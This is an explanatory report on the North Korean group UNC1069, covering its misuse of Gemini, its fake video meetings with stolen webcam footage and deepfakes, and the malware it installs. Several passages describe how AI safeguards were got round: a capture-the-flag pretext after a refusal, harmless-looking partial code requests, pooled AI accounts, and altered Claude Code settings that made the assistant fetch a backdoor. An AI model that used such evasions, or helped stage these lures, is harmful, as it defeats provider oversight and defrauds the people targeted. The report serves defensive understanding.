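# The North Korean group UNC1069: its use of Gemini and deepfake video to steal cryptocurrency

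## Who UNC1069 is and where the evidence comes from

UNC1069 is Google's name for a North Korean hacking group that steals cryptocurrency, chiefly by deceiving people who work with it. On 5 November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* that UNC1069 had used Google's Gemini model to research cryptocurrency, write messages to targets and try to write code that would steal funds. Google disabled the account. It had also seen UNC1069 use deepfake images and video of people in the cryptocurrency industry, but it reported this separately and did not link it to Gemini.

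The stolen money goes to the North Korean state. When it announced seizures on 12 November 2026, the US Justice Department (2026) described cryptocurrency theft as a source of funds for the regime and its weapons programme, and an FBI official put the amount stolen in recent years in the billions of dollars. Radcliffe explains in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that the thefts also bring in foreign currency that international sanctions would otherwise deny the country. Cryptocurrency also suits thieves because a payment goes through for anyone who has the right secret key, whereas a bank can refuse or reverse a suspicious payment. Exchanges and investigators can sometimes freeze the proceeds afterwards if they can trace them.

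A wallet is the software or device that holds those keys, so whoever copies the keys can spend the money. The owner, or a thief, can usually rebuild a wallet from its seed phrase, a list of ordinary words. A lure is a message, invitation, image or video that an attacker makes to win a target's trust and get them to act. A backdoor is malware (malicious software) that gives an attacker continuing remote access to a computer. A deepfake is an image or video made or altered with AI to show a real person doing something they did not do. A genuine recording replayed to a new audience is not a deepfake. The group's fake meetings have involved both, and a victim looking at a small webcam picture may be unable to tell which they are seeing.

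### History and targets

Mandiant, the Google firm that investigates break-ins at victims, has tracked UNC1069 since 2018. Its researchers Inman and Hernandez (2026), in *UNC1069 Targets Cryptocurrency Sector with New Tooling and AI-Enabled Social Engineering*, call the group financially motivated and "suspected with high confidence" to have a North Korean connection. This is an analysts' judgement, and Google's wording has varied. Google Threat Intelligence Group called UNC1069 a North Korean actor without qualification in November 2025, while Reddy (2026), in *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*, covering Google's findings a year later, still uses "suspected". The FBI also makes the attribution without qualification.

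In its earlier years the group targeted traditional finance with spear-phishing (deceptive messages tailored to a particular person). Since at least 2023, according to Inman and Hernandez, it has moved towards "Web3", a loose term for businesses built on the technology behind cryptocurrency. Its targets there include centralized exchanges (companies where customers trade and store cryptocurrency), software developers at financial institutions, technology companies and people at venture capital funds. In 2025 Mandiant also saw it target firms that handle payments, brokerage, wallet infrastructure and staking (locking up cryptocurrency to help run a network and earn a reward).

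Developers and venture capital staff are useful targets for more than their own cryptocurrency. A developer may have access to an employer's systems, and Mandiant notes that UNC1069 and other suspected North Korean groups have previously moved from personal devices to corporate ones. Venture capital staff often take video calls with people they barely know. UNC1069 has also exploited such contact between strangers by posing on Telegram as investors from reputable companies, according to The Hacker News, a security news site that dates the group's activity to at least April 2018.

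Inman and Hernandez judged that UNC1069 had a smaller impact on cryptocurrency heists in 2025 than North Korean groups such as UNC4899, though they give no figures for either. UNC4899, which Google also calls PUKCHONG, is best known for supply-chain compromise, which means tampering with software or services that its victims already trust. Unfinished parts in one of UNC1069's programs suggested to Mandiant's researchers that some of the group's developers are less proficient than those of other North Korean groups, but in the same analysis they said its custom tools showed technical proficiency.

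The October 2026 theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange by trading volume, is not evidence about UNC1069. North Korean hackers took more than $6 billion from the exchange on or about 29 October, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). That is about fifteen times the total for "FaceStealer", the FBI's name for the fake-meeting scheme, to which it attributes more than $400 million in thefts over 18 months. The Justice Department announced its action against FaceStealer and a seizure of Binance funds in the same press release, so a quick reader could mistake them for one case and overstate UNC1069's share. *FBI disrupts intricate North Korean fake-call scheme tied to $400M in crypto* (DiMolfetta, 2026) treats them as separate cases. So does the FBI, which according to Radcliffe ties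 the Binance theft to a campaign it calls TraderTraitor, a name absent from its list of names for the actor behind FaceStealer.

### One group, many names

Security analysts can name a hacking group without knowing who belongs to it. When they notice the same servers, malware or habits in several break-ins, they group those break-ins into a cluster and label it. "UNC" is short for "uncategorized", Google's designation for a cluster still at an early stage of investigation. The group also had a second Google name, MASAN, because Mandiant and Google's Threat Analysis Group each used their own naming system. In July 2026 Google merged the two systems and renamed the group MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, in which NEPTUNE denotes North Korea (Google Threat Intelligence Group, *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System*, 2026). TechRadar's *Google has a new way of talking about the latest cyber threats* points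 out that this added another naming convention only a year after the industry had agreed on a shared table of aliases.

When one company changes its own label for a group, it causes little confusion, but matching labels between companies is harder. The Russian security firm Kaspersky and others use the name BlueNoroff for a North Korean theft group. Inman and Hernandez write that BlueNoroff "overlaps with" UNC1069, which could mean that both names refer to the same people, that one group is part of the other, or that two teams share tools and servers.

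In a public alert of 12 November 2026, *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers*, the FBI goes further and attributes FaceStealer to hackers working for the North Korean state. It lists seven names that others have given them: UNC1069, BlueNoroff, APT38, CryptoCore, Sapphire Sleet, Stardust Chollima and Dangerous Password. This implies that all seven names refer to the same actor.

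The FBI's statement is the later of the two and draws on an investigation with legal powers that no company has. But the alert doesn't explain its list of seven names, and it is meant to help readers recognise a threat by whichever name they know, so a loose match would be enough. Two of the names, UNC1069 and APT38, come from Mandiant's catalogue, where they began as separate entries. Google's July 2026 table lists only UNC1069 and MASAN as former names of MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE. Google Threat Intelligence Group also warns that one firm's groups can rarely be matched exactly to another's, because no two organisations see the same part of the activity.

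Findings about BlueNoroff apply to UNC1069 only to the extent that the two are the same group. For example, Kaspersky reported that BlueNoroff had altered images with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Inman and Hernandez cite this alongside UNC1069's use of Gemini. If the two names refer to one group, UNC1069 has used models from at least two companies, but if the groups only overlap, someone outside UNC1069 may have edited the images. Evidence about North Korean hackers in general can't resolve this, because Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) reports that North Korean actors have adopted AI to varying degrees.

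The identification looks fairly safe for the fake-meeting scheme. In October 2025, Kaspersky documented a campaign it calls GhostCall, which The Hacker News treats as the same campaign that Mandiant investigated. The FBI's description also matches it, including the unusual reuse of earlier victims' webcam footage. The identification is less certain for a finding about what one operator did with one AI tool.

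### Four kinds of evidence

Google knows about the group's use of Gemini because it provides the model. It can see what an account asks and what the model returns, including unsuccessful requests that no victim's computer would reveal, but not what the user does with an answer after copying it elsewhere. Google Threat Intelligence Group therefore writes that UNC1069 generated messages "likely to support" its deceptions, and that it "attempted" to develop theft code. Google's evidence is also limited to its own products and to accounts it has connected to the group. It mentions disabling one account for UNC1069 and more than one for UNC4899. UNC1069 could have done far more of its work through other accounts or other companies' models.

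A different kind of evidence comes from a Mac that Mandiant examined after an attack on a financial technology company, in a case that Inman and Hernandez describe. The machine had no dedicated monitoring product, but Apple's built-in antivirus keeps a record of programs that break its behavioural rules. The investigators used that record to date and order the malware's activity, even for programs that the attackers had deleted. This is strong evidence of what ran on the machine but poor evidence of what the victim saw. The victim reported a video of another company's chief executive that looked like a deepfake, but Mandiant could not recover anything to confirm that AI had produced it. This is also only one case, and the emphasis of the write-up suggests that Mandiant chose to publish it partly because the quantity of malware was unusual.

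Investigators can learn some things from files on the attackers' own servers that they cannot learn from a victim's computer. Mandiant recovered the web page behind the fake meeting and found instructions for Windows as well as for the victim's Mac, so the attackers had prepared for both. Kaspersky found that the GhostCall attackers had secretly recorded victims' webcams, uploaded the footage to their own servers and played it to later targets, according to a passage quoted by The Hacker News. Such files show what the attackers had ready to use, and analysts can examine a video directly instead of relying on someone's memory of a stressful call. The files alone do not show how often the attackers used each one or whether the target fell for it. Investigators also see only what was on the servers at the time, and they still have to work out whose servers they were.

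Law enforcement can collect such material on a larger scale and combine it with victims' complaints. The FBI has identified and seized more than 900 webcam videos of victims, and the Justice Department seized cloud infrastructure that the scheme used. This is the best available evidence of the scheme's reach, but a recording doesn't necessarily mean a theft, because recording starts when a target opens the fake meeting link, before any malware or money is involved. The alert, which was written to persuade people to be careful, gives the $400 million total without showing how investigators arrived at it.

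The FBI uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI, and the Justice Department calls FaceStealer "Super Intelligence-Enabled" in its announcement. Nextgov, DiMolfetta's outlet, reported in October 2026 that the State Department had ordered this wording across all official communications. The term therefore doesn't imply that the hackers have an unusually powerful system.

### The scheme in outline

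The hackers usually begin by taking over the account of someone the target knows, on Telegram or a similar service. They use it to suggest a video call, often to catch up or discuss an investment. They send an ordinary calendar invitation and, shortly before the call, a link to a fake Zoom or Microsoft Teams meeting hosted on their own server. The target sees what appears to be the contact on camera. The hackers then display a message about a supposed problem with the target's sound and offer a fix that tricks the target into installing malware, a technique security researchers call ClickFix. They can then steal any cryptocurrency the computer gives them access to, and they keep the victim's contacts, chat history and webcam recording to use in approaching the next target.

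## What the group used Gemini for

Google Threat Intelligence Group's published account of how UNC1069 used Gemini consists of three short paragraphs, a chart and a note on countermeasures. It describes six uses, which roughly follow the stages of a theft.

### From research to attempted theft

Google doesn't specify which "cryptocurrency concepts" the group researched. Someone posing as an investor has to talk with people in the industry, and a thief has to know which keys control which funds. It's slightly odd that a group with years of experience in this kind of theft needed to look them up. Google mentions disabling only one account, so perhaps it belonged to a newer member. Gemini's help was probably modest, because plenty of websites explain the same concepts.

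UNC1069 also used Gemini to research "the location of users' cryptocurrency wallet application data". Wallet programs store keys in files on the owner's computer, usually encrypted, and the location varies by program. An intruder who knows the location can copy the files without searching the whole machine. Some wallet makers publish these locations for customers who want to make backups, so Gemini may have saved the group time without revealing anything secret. A copied file may also be useless without the owner's password, so a thief may still need to trick the owner into revealing it.

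The group then generated "lure material and other messaging related to cryptocurrency". Google thinks this was probably meant to support social engineering, or manipulating people into giving up access or information. Such text could serve as a first message to a target or describe a plausible investment to discuss on a call. Google doesn't say which use the group intended, or whether it sent any of the text.

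Google describes some messages in Spanish as "work-related excuses and requests to reschedule meetings". Once a target has agreed to a call, such messages would let an attacker who isn't ready, or who is dealing with several targets at once, postpone it without a long silence or clumsy apology that might arouse suspicion. Google presents the messages as an example of hackers overcoming a language barrier to reach more people. In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote more generally that people have long relied on poor grammar and awkward phrasing to spot deceptive messages, and that language models can largely remove those signs. But a translation program could have produced a polite Spanish apology nearly as well, and Google gives no evidence that UNC1069 had previously been unable to approach Spanish speakers.

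For the later stages of a theft, UNC1069 "attempted to misuse Gemini to develop code to steal cryptocurrency". This is the most serious use on the list, and its outcome is the least clear. "Attempted" could mean that Gemini refused, that the code didn't work, or that it worked but Google never saw it in use. Google also doesn't describe what the code was meant to do. It might have searched for wallet files, or moved funds once the attackers had the keys.

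The group also sought help to "craft fraudulent instructions impersonating a software update to extract user credentials", meaning passwords and other login details. This was a request for instructions that would trick people into giving up their credentials, not for password-stealing code. Google notes that UNC1069's deceptions often use language about computer maintenance, as the fake repair in its video meetings does.

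A chart in the PDF edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's report lists two uses that the main text omits. These are comparing providers of virtual private servers (rented machines in data centres) and researching how to set up a command-and-control server, from which attackers send orders to their malware. The caption refers only to a "North Korean threat actor", but the other four entries match the text about UNC1069, so the chart very likely describes the same group. The chart deserves less weight than the text because the same edition's chart for UNC4899 mostly repeats entries from one about a suspected Chinese group, which suggests careless editing.

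### What Google did not publish

Google did not release UNC1069's prompts or Gemini's answers. It dates the activity only to "recent operations" and doesn't identify the version of Gemini, which matters because versions differ a lot in how well they write code. It also doesn't report how often Gemini refused, whether any code worked, or whether any of the messages reached a victim.

Google gave more detail about other hackers in the same report. It printed prompts from a malicious program that a Russian group used, named the Gemini version that another malicious program used, and described Gemini refusing a request from a China-linked group. Google's account of UNC1069 doesn't mention any refusals, but Gemini may have refused some of the group's requests.

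The biggest gap is that nothing links the Gemini account to a particular victim. Google has made such a link for another group. In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that UNC6418, which it has not attributed to any country, had used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials, then sent deceptive messages to those same accounts. The November 2025 report on UNC1069 is good evidence that the group tried to use Gemini to help with thefts, but it doesn't show that Gemini contributed to any particular one.

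### Google's countermeasures

Google disabled the account. Google Threat Intelligence Group says Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, used what it learned to strengthen the model and its classifiers, which are automated filters for harmful requests and answers. The aim was for Gemini to refuse to help with "these types of attacks" in future. Google gives no figures for refusals before and after the change. It uses the same wording about several other groups, so it's hard to know what it changed because of UNC1069.

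Someone whose account is disabled can open another or switch to another company's model, sometimes with very little effort. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that one China-linked group had tried to use a tool that automatically registers premium AI accounts, and that another had pooled accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. The report gives no sign that UNC1069 did the same, but the tools were publicly available.

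Better filters face another problem, because most of what UNC1069 asked for is harmless when someone else asks for it. Office workers reschedule meetings in Spanish, people backing up a wallet need to know where it stores its data, and IT departments write instructions for software updates. A filter strict enough to block these requests from a thief would block them from everyone. Google acknowledged this when it described the China-linked group that Gemini had refused. The hackers asked again while pretending to be in a "capture-the-flag" contest, a legal competition in which people practise breaking into systems, and Gemini gave them useful help. Google pointed out that the same questions would have been benign from a real contestant.

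Even a request for code can look harmless if it covers only part of a malicious program. Google Threat Intelligence Group described a malicious program called HONESTCUE that sends Gemini a fixed request for a small piece of software, then uses the result to download and run more malware. Google judged that the request was unlikely to look malicious to anyone unaware of the surrounding malware. A request for a complete program to steal cryptocurrency is much easier to recognise, so improved filters probably help most with requests of that kind.

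To identify the milder requests as misuse, Google has to know who is making them. Joyce (2025), Google's vice-president for threat intelligence, wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that the company's knowledge of state-backed hackers and their campaigns can supply the context needed to recognise misuse. Google can act on that knowledge only after it has linked an account to a group, so an account it never links could keep asking for excuses in Spanish. Google hasn't explained how it made the link for UNC1069.

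### Productivity or new capabilities

Google Threat Intelligence Group opened its November 2025 report with the claim that attackers had gone beyond "productivity gains" (doing familiar tasks faster or more easily) and were "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". The claim about novelty rests on five malicious programs, none of which Google attributes to UNC1069. Google had seen three in real operations and classed the other two as experimental. The clearest example is PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian group APT28 used against Ukraine. PROMPTSTEAL used a language model to write its commands while it was running on the victim's computer, whereas ordinary malware carries its commands with it.

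On the same day, Google (2025) used softer language in a short announcement, writing that adversaries were "experimenting with novel AI-enabled operations", and Joyce also described attackers as experimenting.

UNC1069 did nothing like this with Gemini. It asked for information, text and code, as most people do with a chatbot. In a note on the group, Google compares the activity to its earlier findings about attackers using Gemini "for productivity vs. novel capabilities". Google repeats the note after its accounts of Chinese and Iranian groups, so it may not have thought much about UNC1069 in particular, but the comparison fits the six uses well. Skilled criminals could do all of them without AI. Writing in Spanish is probably the best candidate for a new capability. If nobody in the group could do it convincingly, Gemini may have let the group target new victims, though human translators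 or translation software could have done that too.

Mandiant's Inman and Hernandez nevertheless wrote in February 2026 that UNC1069 had moved on to novel AI-enabled lures. This doesn't contradict Google's note, which concerns what the group did with Gemini. The lures are deepfakes, which Google reported as "beyond" the group's misuse of Gemini. "Novel" also means different things in the two cases. Malware that consults a language model was new to Google's analysts, whereas deepfakes had been around for years and were new only to this group. Even together, the two statements don't show that Gemini gave UNC1069 a new way to steal.

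There is also little sign that the group's use of Gemini differed from earlier misuse. Google's baseline is its January 2025 report, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, which Joyce summarises as finding that attackers had until then used Gemini mostly for productivity gains. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group described North Korean hackers as continuing to misuse AI tools to support cryptocurrency theft.

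UNC4899, the North Korean group that specialises in supply-chain compromise, used Gemini more ambitiously. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, it developed code, improved its tools and researched exploits, which take advantage of software flaws. Google thinks the group was probably working on ways to attack modern web browsers and "edge devices", such as routers and firewalls, which sit between an organisation's network and the internet. A working exploit might let hackers into a system without the long deception that UNC1069 relies on. Google discusses UNC4899's activity as an attempt to develop novel capabilities and UNC1069's as social engineering. But it doesn't report that UNC4899 produced a working exploit, so the two groups may have differed only in what they were trying to do.

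### What Google reported in 2026

Google's February and May 2026 reports on the misuse of AI don't name UNC1069. The group may still have been using Gemini, since Google includes only selected cases in these reports and doesn't publish a full list of the accounts it disables.

Google Threat Intelligence Group reported on the group again on 16 November 2026, under its new name, MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE. According to Reddy, Google described several break-ins at cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe that combined "AI-enabled social engineering" with abuse of the victims' own AI coding assistants. Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* (2026), an AI incident register entry that draws on Reddy's article, says the hackers used deception to get in and then reached the organisations' internal code repositories. There they altered configuration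 files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, so that it downloaded a backdoor.

This method takes advantage of shared settings. A coding assistant can run commands on a developer's computer, and a team can keep the assistant's settings in the same repository as its code. Anyone who can edit the repository may therefore be able to influence what the assistant does for every developer on the project. By deceiving one developer, the attackers could also reach colleagues they never spoke to. Bureau of AI advises organisations to restrict who can change the settings files and to review every change.

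Google called the break-ins an evolution in North Korea's use of generative AI as a weapon, and the method is more clearly new than anything in the 2025 account. But the AI system involved belonged to the victims. Changing a configuration file doesn't require help from a language model, so the break-ins provide little evidence of how much the hackers' own use of AI had advanced.

Bureau of AI also notes that nobody has reported which AI tool the hackers used for the "AI-enabled" initial deception, and the phrase could cover anything from a translated message to a deepfake video. CoinLab's *Google reports AI-tool tampering in attacks on crypto firms* (2026) mentions fake recruiters, which would be a change from the earlier schemes, where the hackers posed as investors and familiar contacts. Google's update also described an exposed server with an AI system set up to look for software flaws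 and run draft exploits automatically. EconoTimes' *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route* (2026) treats that system as separate from the break-ins, so it shouldn't count as evidence of what UNC1069 can do.

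## How the fake video meetings are made

The hackers send their first message from a hijacked account, which may be on Telegram, LinkedIn, Slack or Discord. The FBI says they can also read the account's old chats and use them to tailor the invitation to an important contact. JUMPSEC, a security firm that analysed the fake meetings in July 2026, describes a target who had met the account's owner at a dinner. The sender's profile was genuine, so checking it wouldn't have helped.

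The owner of a hijacked account may notice and warn people, but the warning may not reach the account's contacts. In the case Inman and Hernandez describe, the owner of the stolen Telegram account had posted a warning from a different social media profile, which contacts who only used Telegram could easily have missed.

The hackers can also set up a meeting without a hijacked account. The security firm Arctic Wolf investigated a break-in at a North American cryptocurrency company that began with an email from someone posing as the head of legal at a consulting firm. According to Arctic Wolf's *BlueNoroff Uses ClickFix, Fileless PowerShell, and AI-Generated Fake Zoom Meetings*, the email contained an invitation from Calendly, a legitimate appointment-booking service, for a meeting about five months later. When the victim accepted, the booking created a Google Meet event, and the attacker then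 replaced its link with one to a fake Zoom page. (Arctic Wolf and the other security firms in this section attribute the meetings to BlueNoroff, which for this scheme is probably the same group as UNC1069.) Huntress, another security firm, investigated a case in June 2025 in which several weeks passed between the booking and the call. These invitations lacked the urgency that many people have learned to treat as a sign of a scam.

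The fake link can begin with "zoom" and still lead to a server that has nothing to do with Zoom, because whoever registers a domain name can put almost any words in front of it. The part that identifies the owner comes just before the first single slash, where few people look. The rest of the link imitates a real invitation, with a meeting number and password. Arctic Wolf found more than 80 Zoom and Teams lookalike names that the hackers had registered between late 2025 and March 2026.

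### Inside the meeting page

The link opens a web page that imitates Zoom or Teams. Arctic Wolf recovered 12 versions of the page, six imitating each service, all built on the same framework. The page shows a loading symbol fetched from the real company's servers. After a few seconds, the target types a name and clicks to join. The browser asks for permission to use the camera and microphone, as it would for any video call.

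The target then sees tiles for other participants, which show looping video clips or still pictures. A green border moves from one tile to another every three to five seconds, as if the participants were taking turns to speak. In the versions Arctic Wolf studied, none of these participants was live. The hackers can choose different people to show each target, so a venture capitalist might see partners from other funds and the founders of cryptocurrency companies.

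In the GhostCall campaign, the page showed three participants. When a participant's clip ended, the page switched to their profile picture, as a real call does when someone turns off their camera. This detail comes from Poliverso's *Crypto wasted*, a repost of Kaspersky's technical report.

Once the target allows access to the camera, the page also secretly records them. It captures the video separately from the on-screen preview and sends it to the hackers' server. Some versions send silent video in one-second pieces, and others send sharper video with sound in ten-second pieces. Kaspersky describes the recording as starting after the target grants camera access, which browsers normally require, while the FBI says it starts when the target clicks the link.

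If a target grants camera access but then becomes suspicious and leaves, the hackers still have some footage. They can't take over that person's Telegram account without getting malware onto the computer, but they could use the person's face in a fake meeting with another target.

### The operator and the script

JUMPSEC could study the meeting software in unusual detail because the hackers had left files on their servers that turn a web page's compressed code back into the readable original. The firm used these files to build a working copy of the software. It found that a human operator runs each meeting from a control panel, which makes this version more flexible than a page that plays a fixed sequence.

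At first the target waits alone in what looks like an empty meeting. Meanwhile, the page checks the browser for cryptocurrency wallets. Many wallets are browser extensions that web pages can detect, so that the owner can use them to pay or log in. The page sends the result to the operator, who can decide whether the target is worth pursuing before sending any malware. JUMPSEC found this check in the code, but the code doesn't show how often operators give up on someone without a wallet. A developer without one might still have valuable access to an employer's systems.

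When the operator joins, the software sends the target a silent, prepared video as though it came from a live camera. About two and a half seconds later, the supposed contact asks in the chat whether the target can hear them and says the target's own camera and sound are fine. Four seconds after that, the contact complains that their microphone keeps cutting out and blames an outdated Zoom component. After another four seconds, the page shows a notice that the component needs updating.

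In the FBI's version of the excuse, the contact writes that some of the others can't hear the target. The extra participants add pressure, because the target seems to be the only one with a problem and to be holding everyone up. Kaspersky found that the hackers blamed restrictions on the target's internet address before they switched to blaming sound problems. In Kaspersky's Zoom examples, the error appeared three to five seconds after the meeting screen, while Arctic Wolf measured eight seconds.

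A sound problem is a particularly useful excuse because the participants are recordings and can't answer questions. It explains their silence and moves the conversation to text, where the operator can reply as the contact. The short delay also gives the target little time to study the faces. A July 2026 version of the software has a setting that turns off the false fault and lets the meeting continue like a normal call. JUMPSEC suggests that the hackers may sometimes want to build rapport first, but it doesn't describe a meeting where they did.

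### Real recordings mistaken for deepfakes

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that UNC1069 had used deepfakes to spread a backdoor called BIGMACHO, disguised as a "Zoom SDK". A software development kit (SDK) is a set of components for programmers. Nobody needs to install one to join a call, but the name may seem plausible to someone whose audio has just failed. Google described the campaign in two sentences and didn't explain how it recognised the deepfakes, what was used to make them, or whether targets saw them during a meeting or beforehand.

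The accounts from victims have more detail but are harder to verify. Huntress describes an employee of a cryptocurrency foundation who joined a group call and saw "several deepfakes of known senior leadership", along with people from outside the organisation. When the employee's microphone didn't work, the deepfakes "told them" that a Zoom extension would fix it. Huntress examined the malware closely but doesn't explain how it knew that the faces were deepfakes. If the figures on screen spoke about the extension, the hackers must have had more than silent webcam clips. But "told them" could also refer to written messages, and the link to the extension did arrive through Telegram.

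Mandiant couldn't confirm a victim's report of seeing a deepfake chief executive. Inman and Hernandez note that the incident resembles an earlier public report that also alleged deepfakes. The resemblance makes it more likely that both incidents involved the same scheme, but it's weak evidence of AI, because two people who saw the same kind of stolen recording could both mistake it for a deepfake.

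Kaspersky, which was following victims' public accounts of the attacks, found that many initially thought AI had generated the videos. They were actually replayed webcam recordings of earlier targets. Kaspersky lists Huntress among the firms that had already published on GhostCall, so the foundation employee may well have made the same mistake.

Someone who later learns that a colleague was never on the call may mistake stolen webcam footage for a deepfake, because deepfakes are much better known. The silence and looping movement of a replayed clip might also make it seem artificial.

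Kaspersky found that the hackers had used GPT-4o on some pictures, which the summary of Kaspersky's *Crypto wasted* calls "ChatGPT-enhanced images". Enhancing an image could just mean sharpening a small profile photo, which is far from creating a fake video of a person.

### Arctic Wolf's study of the hackers' files

Arctic Wolf's study provides the most detailed evidence of how the hackers prepare the participants. After the break-in, which began on 23 January 2026, the firm traced the hackers' media server and recovered more than 950 files. It identified 100 people in the files besides the original victim. Of these, 41 were in the United States, 80 worked in cryptocurrency or investment, and 45 were chief executives or founders. Most timestamps in the data fall within Korean working hours, Monday to Friday.

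The total includes near-duplicate files. Arctic Wolf copied 740 files on 24 March 2026 and had 256 from an earlier copy, but both folders in the earlier copy were nearly identical to folders in the later one. Arctic Wolf also calls all 100 people targets with evidence of compromise, which seems too strong. It had video recordings of 36 of them and listed another 48 as archived, meaning their files had once been on the server but were no longer available at the same addresses. One folder held only profile photos taken from websites and social media, which the hackers could have collected without contacting the person.

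Arctic Wolf found three kinds of participant:

- **Stolen footage** shows a real person whom the hackers recorded in an earlier fake meeting. They trimmed some of the clips and converted others to a different format.
- **AI still images** fill the tiles of participants who seem to have their cameras off. The file names match real people.
- **Composite videos** place an AI-generated face on the recorded movements of someone else. Arctic Wolf thinks the hackers most likely filmed themselves nodding, smiling and gesturing.

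The evidence for stolen footage is good, and Kaspersky and the FBI also found it. The evidence for AI still images is also good, but it covers very few files. Arctic Wolf confirmed that GPT-4o had made eight images: seven portraits and an icon for the meeting page.

Arctic Wolf inferred the composites from two clues. Each of the seven portraits had a video with the same name, which suggests that the portrait supplied the face for the video. Metadata, the technical information in a file, also showed that the hackers had recorded video on their own computers and edited it in Adobe Premiere Pro. But a matching name could mean only that both files belonged to the same fake participant, and that the portrait was the profile picture shown when the video stopped. People also use Premiere Pro to edit ordinary footage.

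Arctic Wolf's explanation also doesn't fully account for how the hackers made the faces move convincingly. GPT-4o, the only AI generator the company detected, produced still portraits, and none of the other programs on the company's list is a dedicated face-swapping tool. The hackers may have used one that left no trace, so the explanation could still be right, but it's less certain than Arctic Wolf's description of a four-stage "deepfake production pipeline" implies.

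It is also unclear how many composites there were. Arctic Wolf links the main Premiere Pro project to 73 videos in some parts of its report and to 117 in another, without explaining the difference. Both figures count videos edited with the project, whether or not they were deepfakes.

### What image provenance data can prove

Arctic Wolf could be confident about the eight images because OpenAI attaches a signed record to images its tools generate. The record follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). It names the program that made the image and contains a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the image data. OpenAI signs the record with a secret key, and other people can check the signature without that key. If someone later alters the image or the record, the check will fail.

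A valid record is therefore strong evidence that OpenAI's tool produced the file. It doesn't identify who requested the image, and on its own it may not show whether they started with a real photograph. So the images that Arctic Wolf calls AI-generated and those Kaspersky calls enhanced could have been made the same way.

The absence of a signed record proves very little about whether an image or video is AI-generated. Some AI tools never add one. A screenshot copies the picture but not the data attached to it, and many programs and websites discard that data when they convert or compress an image. Arctic Wolf found no signs of AI generation in the metadata of the webcam folders, but the hackers had encoded their videos with the program FFmpeg, and this normally doesn't carry over a signed record from the source material. A deepfake encoded this way could have metadata that looks just like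 a genuine recording's.

The collection therefore contains at least eight AI-made files. AI may also have been used to make some of the other files, which are about 99% of the collection.

### JUMPSEC's deepfake claim

JUMPSEC also states that the hackers use ChatGPT to generate faces and combine them with real body movements. This is consistent with Arctic Wolf's account, but JUMPSEC doesn't publish any video, image metadata or editing files to support it. The source code it obtained can show that an operator plays a prepared video as if it were live, but not how the video was made. The deepfake in JUMPSEC's own demonstration was a simulation.

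JUMPSEC cites Arctic Wolf's report when it explains why it attributes the campaign to BlueNoroff, so it may have taken the claim about faces from there too. But JUMPSEC says the movements came from people the hackers had recorded in earlier meetings, while Arctic Wolf thinks the hackers probably recorded themselves. JUMPSEC may have unpublished evidence, or it may have merged Arctic Wolf's separate descriptions of stolen footage and composites. Until it publishes more evidence, its claim shouldn't count as a second independent finding.

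### The FBI's victim videos

The FBI has seized at least 900 webcam videos of victims, far more footage than any of the security firms has. The bureau says the hackers often play several videos at once to make a meeting look busy.

The FBI also reports that the group has begun to make deepfakes with AI. These tend to show well-known people in the cryptocurrency industry and are made from public photos or videos. Deepfakes are most useful for impersonating these people because a famous founder has plenty of pictures online, while the hackers only have a stolen recording if they have already lured that person into a fake meeting. A deepfake can replace the stolen footage or appear beside it, and it only has to look as good as ordinary webcam video.

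Even so, the FBI says the scheme "continues to overwhelmingly rely on the theft of genuine victim videos". It doesn't say how many deepfakes it found or give a percentage, and one can't be worked out from the 900 videos because the FBI counted only footage of victims. The word "begun" is also a little odd, given that Google had reported deepfakes a year earlier, though the FBI may mean that they are still a small part of the scheme. Its judgement about genuine footage deserves considerable weight, because it had access to the seized files and victims' reports, and Kaspersky's findings from the hackers' server agree with it.

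Some news coverage emphasized deepfakes. The full headline of The Hacker News' *FBI Says North Korean Hackers Stole Over $400 Million in Crypto* (2026) attributes the entire sum to "Deepfake Video Calls". CyberSec24's *FBI Seizes Deepfake Video-Call Crypto Theft Network* (2026) also applies the word to the whole operation, although the article explains that the hackers could show either prerecorded webcam footage or a deepfake. Zorz (2026), in *Stolen webcam clips of 900+ victims*, put the genuine footage in the headline. Potential targets who have heard only about deepfakes may inspect a face for flaws that a stolen recording of a real colleague won't have.

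## From the fake repair to the theft

The fake repair gets the target to run the attacker's program, so the attacker doesn't need a stolen password or a software flaw, as intruders normally do. Security updates therefore give little protection, since they mostly fix flaws.

The supposed contact may ask the target to click an "update", run a script, or paste code into a terminal, the window for typing commands to a computer. The code on the page Mandiant recovered was a list of commands, and Inman and Hernandez found that only one of them started the infection. The others dealt with sound equipment and software updates, as a real repair might. A target who looked up the first line or two would have found nothing wrong.

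The FBI points out that by the time the request comes, the target has received at least two messages from the contact's real account and has waited in what looks like a meeting lobby. The other participants on the call add to the pressure. Many targets are developers, who paste commands into terminals as part of their work, so the request may not seem odd to them. In the Justice Department's announcement, Patrick Grandy of the FBI's Los Angeles office said the scheme could deceive "even the most experienced technical and security conscious computer user".

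### Seven kinds of malware on one Mac

In its investigation at the financial technology company, Mandiant found seven malware families on one person's Mac (a family is a set of programs built from the same code). It had previously tracked only one of them, SUGARLOADER.

| Job | Malware | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Opening access | WAVESHAPER | Gave the hackers their first backdoor and brought in HYPERCALL |
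| Fetching more tools | HYPERCALL, SUGARLOADER | Downloaded the other malware |
| Keeping access | HIDDENCALL, SILENCELIFT | HIDDENCALL let a person operate the Mac remotely; SILENCELIFT sent details of the system to the hackers' server |
| Collecting data | DEEPBREATH, CHROMEPUSH | Gathered passwords, messages, notes and browser data |

SUGARLOADER also helped the hackers keep their access, because they set it to start whenever the Mac did. It couldn't set this up itself, so Mandiant thinks someone did it by hand through one of the other programs.

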